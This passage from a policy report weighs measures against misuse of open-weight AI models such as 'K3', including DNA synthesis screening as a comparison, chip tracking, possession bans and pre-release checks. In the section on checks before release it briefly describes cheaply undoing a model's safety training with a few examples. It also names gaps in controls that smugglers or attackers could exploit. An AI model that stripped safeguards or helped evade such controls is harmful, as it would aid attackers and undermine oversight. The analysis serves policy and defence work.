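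Despite its high coverage, screening failed a careful test. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) describes ordering genetic material related to the poison ricin or the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped it, and the combined deliveries would have let a skilled person make the virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that 12 of the suppliers were in the consortium, so at least ten members must have shipped.

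In the formula, the estimate of market share makes g about 0.8, but b was only 2 in 38, or about 5%, for a customer trying to get past the checks. If that rate held across the consortium's share of the market, screening would stop about 4% of such orders. The consortium called the test misleading and said that its members had screened both the orders and the customer correctly. The objection is fair, because the suppliers knew that the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a stranger might well have had more trouble. But a criminal can steal a respectable customer's identity, as the Storm-2139 group did with Microsoft accounts.

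In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set separate targets for coverage and performance. By 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep it unclear which suppliers are lax, so that a criminal refused by one company cannot easily tell where to go next. This would reduce displacement, but it could not work for K3, because an inference provider has to advertise the models it sells.

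On 5 November 2026 the United States replaced its earlier framework for screening DNA orders with stricter rules. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test suppliers with orders designed to fool them. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

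Like the Pentagon's rules on Chinese AI, the policy works by setting conditions on government spending. A private laboratory can still buy from a supplier that does no screening, and NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for it. NTI wants Congress to extend the screening requirement to every supplier.

### Duties on repositories and small hosts

A government could likewise extend its AI duties to every host and repository within its reach. This would mainly affect casual abusers. If coverage of casual abusers rose from 0.7 to 0.85, the share of their abuse prevented would rise from 32% to 38%. Raising coverage of skilled attackers from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the share of their harm prevented only from 3% to 5%, because nine in ten of those stopped would still move elsewhere.

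The cost of checking customers would fall mostly on the smallest hosts. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 to check the customer behind a gene-length DNA order, and describes cost as a major reason many suppliers don't screen. A similar check would be a trivial expense for a host that rents out two servers for K3 at $35,000 a month. But if a new customer rented one gaming card, which is enough to run a small model, for an hour at 50 cents, the check would cost more than the entire sale.

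Foreign firms are harder to include. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* counts 111 companies in the United States that make DNA to order, 77 in China and 31 in India, where no law requires them to screen. But according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Americans buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so many foreign suppliers have a reason to follow American rules. A Chinese repository such as ModelScope gives its models away and depends less on American customers. Some foreign hosts may also help the attacker. Ansari reviewed controls on running models and found none that was adequate when a capable state was running the model itself.

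### Controls in chips and on their sale

Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory are DNA screening's equivalent of private computers. The November policy requires new machines to run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised. It does not cover the many machines already in use, according to a Chinese report on the policy, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Manufacturers may offer to buy these back but do not have to.

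An AI chip that blocked forbidden models would be much harder to build than the DNA machine, which compares a sequence with a list of dangerous ones. A chip multiplies numbers, and those numbers look much the same whether they come from K3, a modified copy of K3 or an American model.

Counting calculations is more realistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty possible controls, including security circuits that would give a chip an allowance of calculations and block further work once the allowance was used up. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100 chip, but nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature, which would make it widespread between 2032 and 2034.

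Most plans for such chips aim to control training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining limits on calculation with licences and a worldwide register of chips to stop the training of extremely powerful models. A calculation allowance small enough to stop a criminal from running K3 on sixteen chips would also stop a hospital from running an approved model on the same number, unless the hospital obtained a licence.

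Congress is considering a simpler measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up somewhere forbidden. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, statements by the companies, and signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

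The signal method relies on the speed of light, which is roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the message has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. Nvidia has developed software that estimates location this way, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. But Nvidia describes its monitoring service as optional, and a smuggler would not choose to install it.

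The bill may also be slow and easy to evade. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and one of the ways it allows owners to comply is through "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before inspectors arrive. Negotiators may add the bill to the annual defence act, whose final text Rehman expected in December.

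Tracking would not reveal which model a chip runs, but it could still make K3 more expensive for a gang or a foreign state that relies on smuggled chips. If this cut skilled attackers' effectiveness outside the duty from 0.9 to 0.7, the share of harm prevented would rise from 3% to about 6%. Tracking would do nothing about small models on home computers. An early draft of the bill excluded consumer hardware altogether, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

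### Penalties for possession

A government could also punish people who have the model. Senator Josh Hawley came close to proposing this on 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law. Anyone who wilfully broke the ban would face the penalties for breaking export controls, which according to TechInformed (2025) are up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for a person or $100 million for a company. AGORA lists the bill as proposed but not enacted.

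TechInformed and 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* both read the bill as covering downloads. The bill does not ban possession itself, so people who already had the files could apparently keep them. It also does not define "importation", so a court would have to decide whether someone imports K3 by downloading it from an American server or copying it from a friend's hard drive.

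A clear ban on possessing the models would deter start-ups and hobbyists, whom duties on large firms do not reach. It would do little more to deter a bank robber who uses AI, because he already risks prison for the robbery. The police would also have trouble finding the files, since a model on a private computer doesn't alert anyone to its presence. At best, the ban would let the police arrest someone they already suspected before he could carry out an attack.

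Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told 404 Media that the bill's penalties were "potentially ruinous" for researchers and ordinary users. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could weaken the American lead it was supposed to protect. The bill defines AI to include any automated system that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which could cover much ordinary software. A narrower offence, such as having a model with the intent to commit fraud, would spare researchers, but prosecutors would have to prove the intent.

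### Checks before release

All of these measures deal with copies that people already have. A check before release happens while the developer still has the only copy, so the developer can keep the weights private if the result is bad.

The check has to measure what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Checking only whether K3 refuses to write malware would therefore reveal little about what it could do after its release.

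The result can also go out of date. Under most laws, the amount of computation used in training determines which models need scrutiny. Ansari warns that a model trained with 10^24 operations may match one trained with 10^26 if its user has it attempt each problem many times. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25, only the second would automatically count as a systemic risk. Models that run on home computers often fall below such thresholds.

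British and American institutes tested K3 within a week of its launch, so a check does not have to delay a release for long. The hard part is making a foreign developer such as Moonshot wait for the result.

If the main developers cooperated, a check could do more against skilled attackers than the other measures on intermediaries or chips. Those who lost their accounts would have only older open models. If this reduced their effectiveness from 0.9 to 0.6, the duty would prevent 7% of their harm. The check would also prevent harm by attackers who never used a covered firm, which the formula doesn't count. But one developer could undo most of this by publishing an equally capable model. Meanwhile, honest users would have to do without a model they could run themselves.

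### Stronger defences

Defences work against attackers whichever model they use and wherever they run it. If a duty prevents 3% of attacks and better security stops 30% of the rest, the harm that remains is

0.97 × 0.70 ≈ 68%

of the original. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the security. In computing, much of the necessary work is unglamorous, such as fixing the basic weaknesses that the attacks on South Korean banks exposed.

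DNA screening is a defence of this kind, as well as a comparison for AI rules. Someone who gets dangerous advice from K3 on a private server still needs physical material to make a virus. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The duty would fall mainly on DNA manufacturers, but leaders of American manufacturers signed the letter too.

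In reporting that 王 relies on, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that DNA screening is only one tool among many, since people can make dangerous pathogens in other ways. She wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that how AI could help with such defences deserves at least as much attention as its dangers.

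Defences are expensive, and the people who most need them often can't afford them. A village clinic, for example, probably can't hire a security team as a large bank can. Defences also take time to develop, especially in biology, where a new vaccine can take years. Some harms have hardly any defence. A woman can protect her photographs from a nudify program only by keeping them off the internet.
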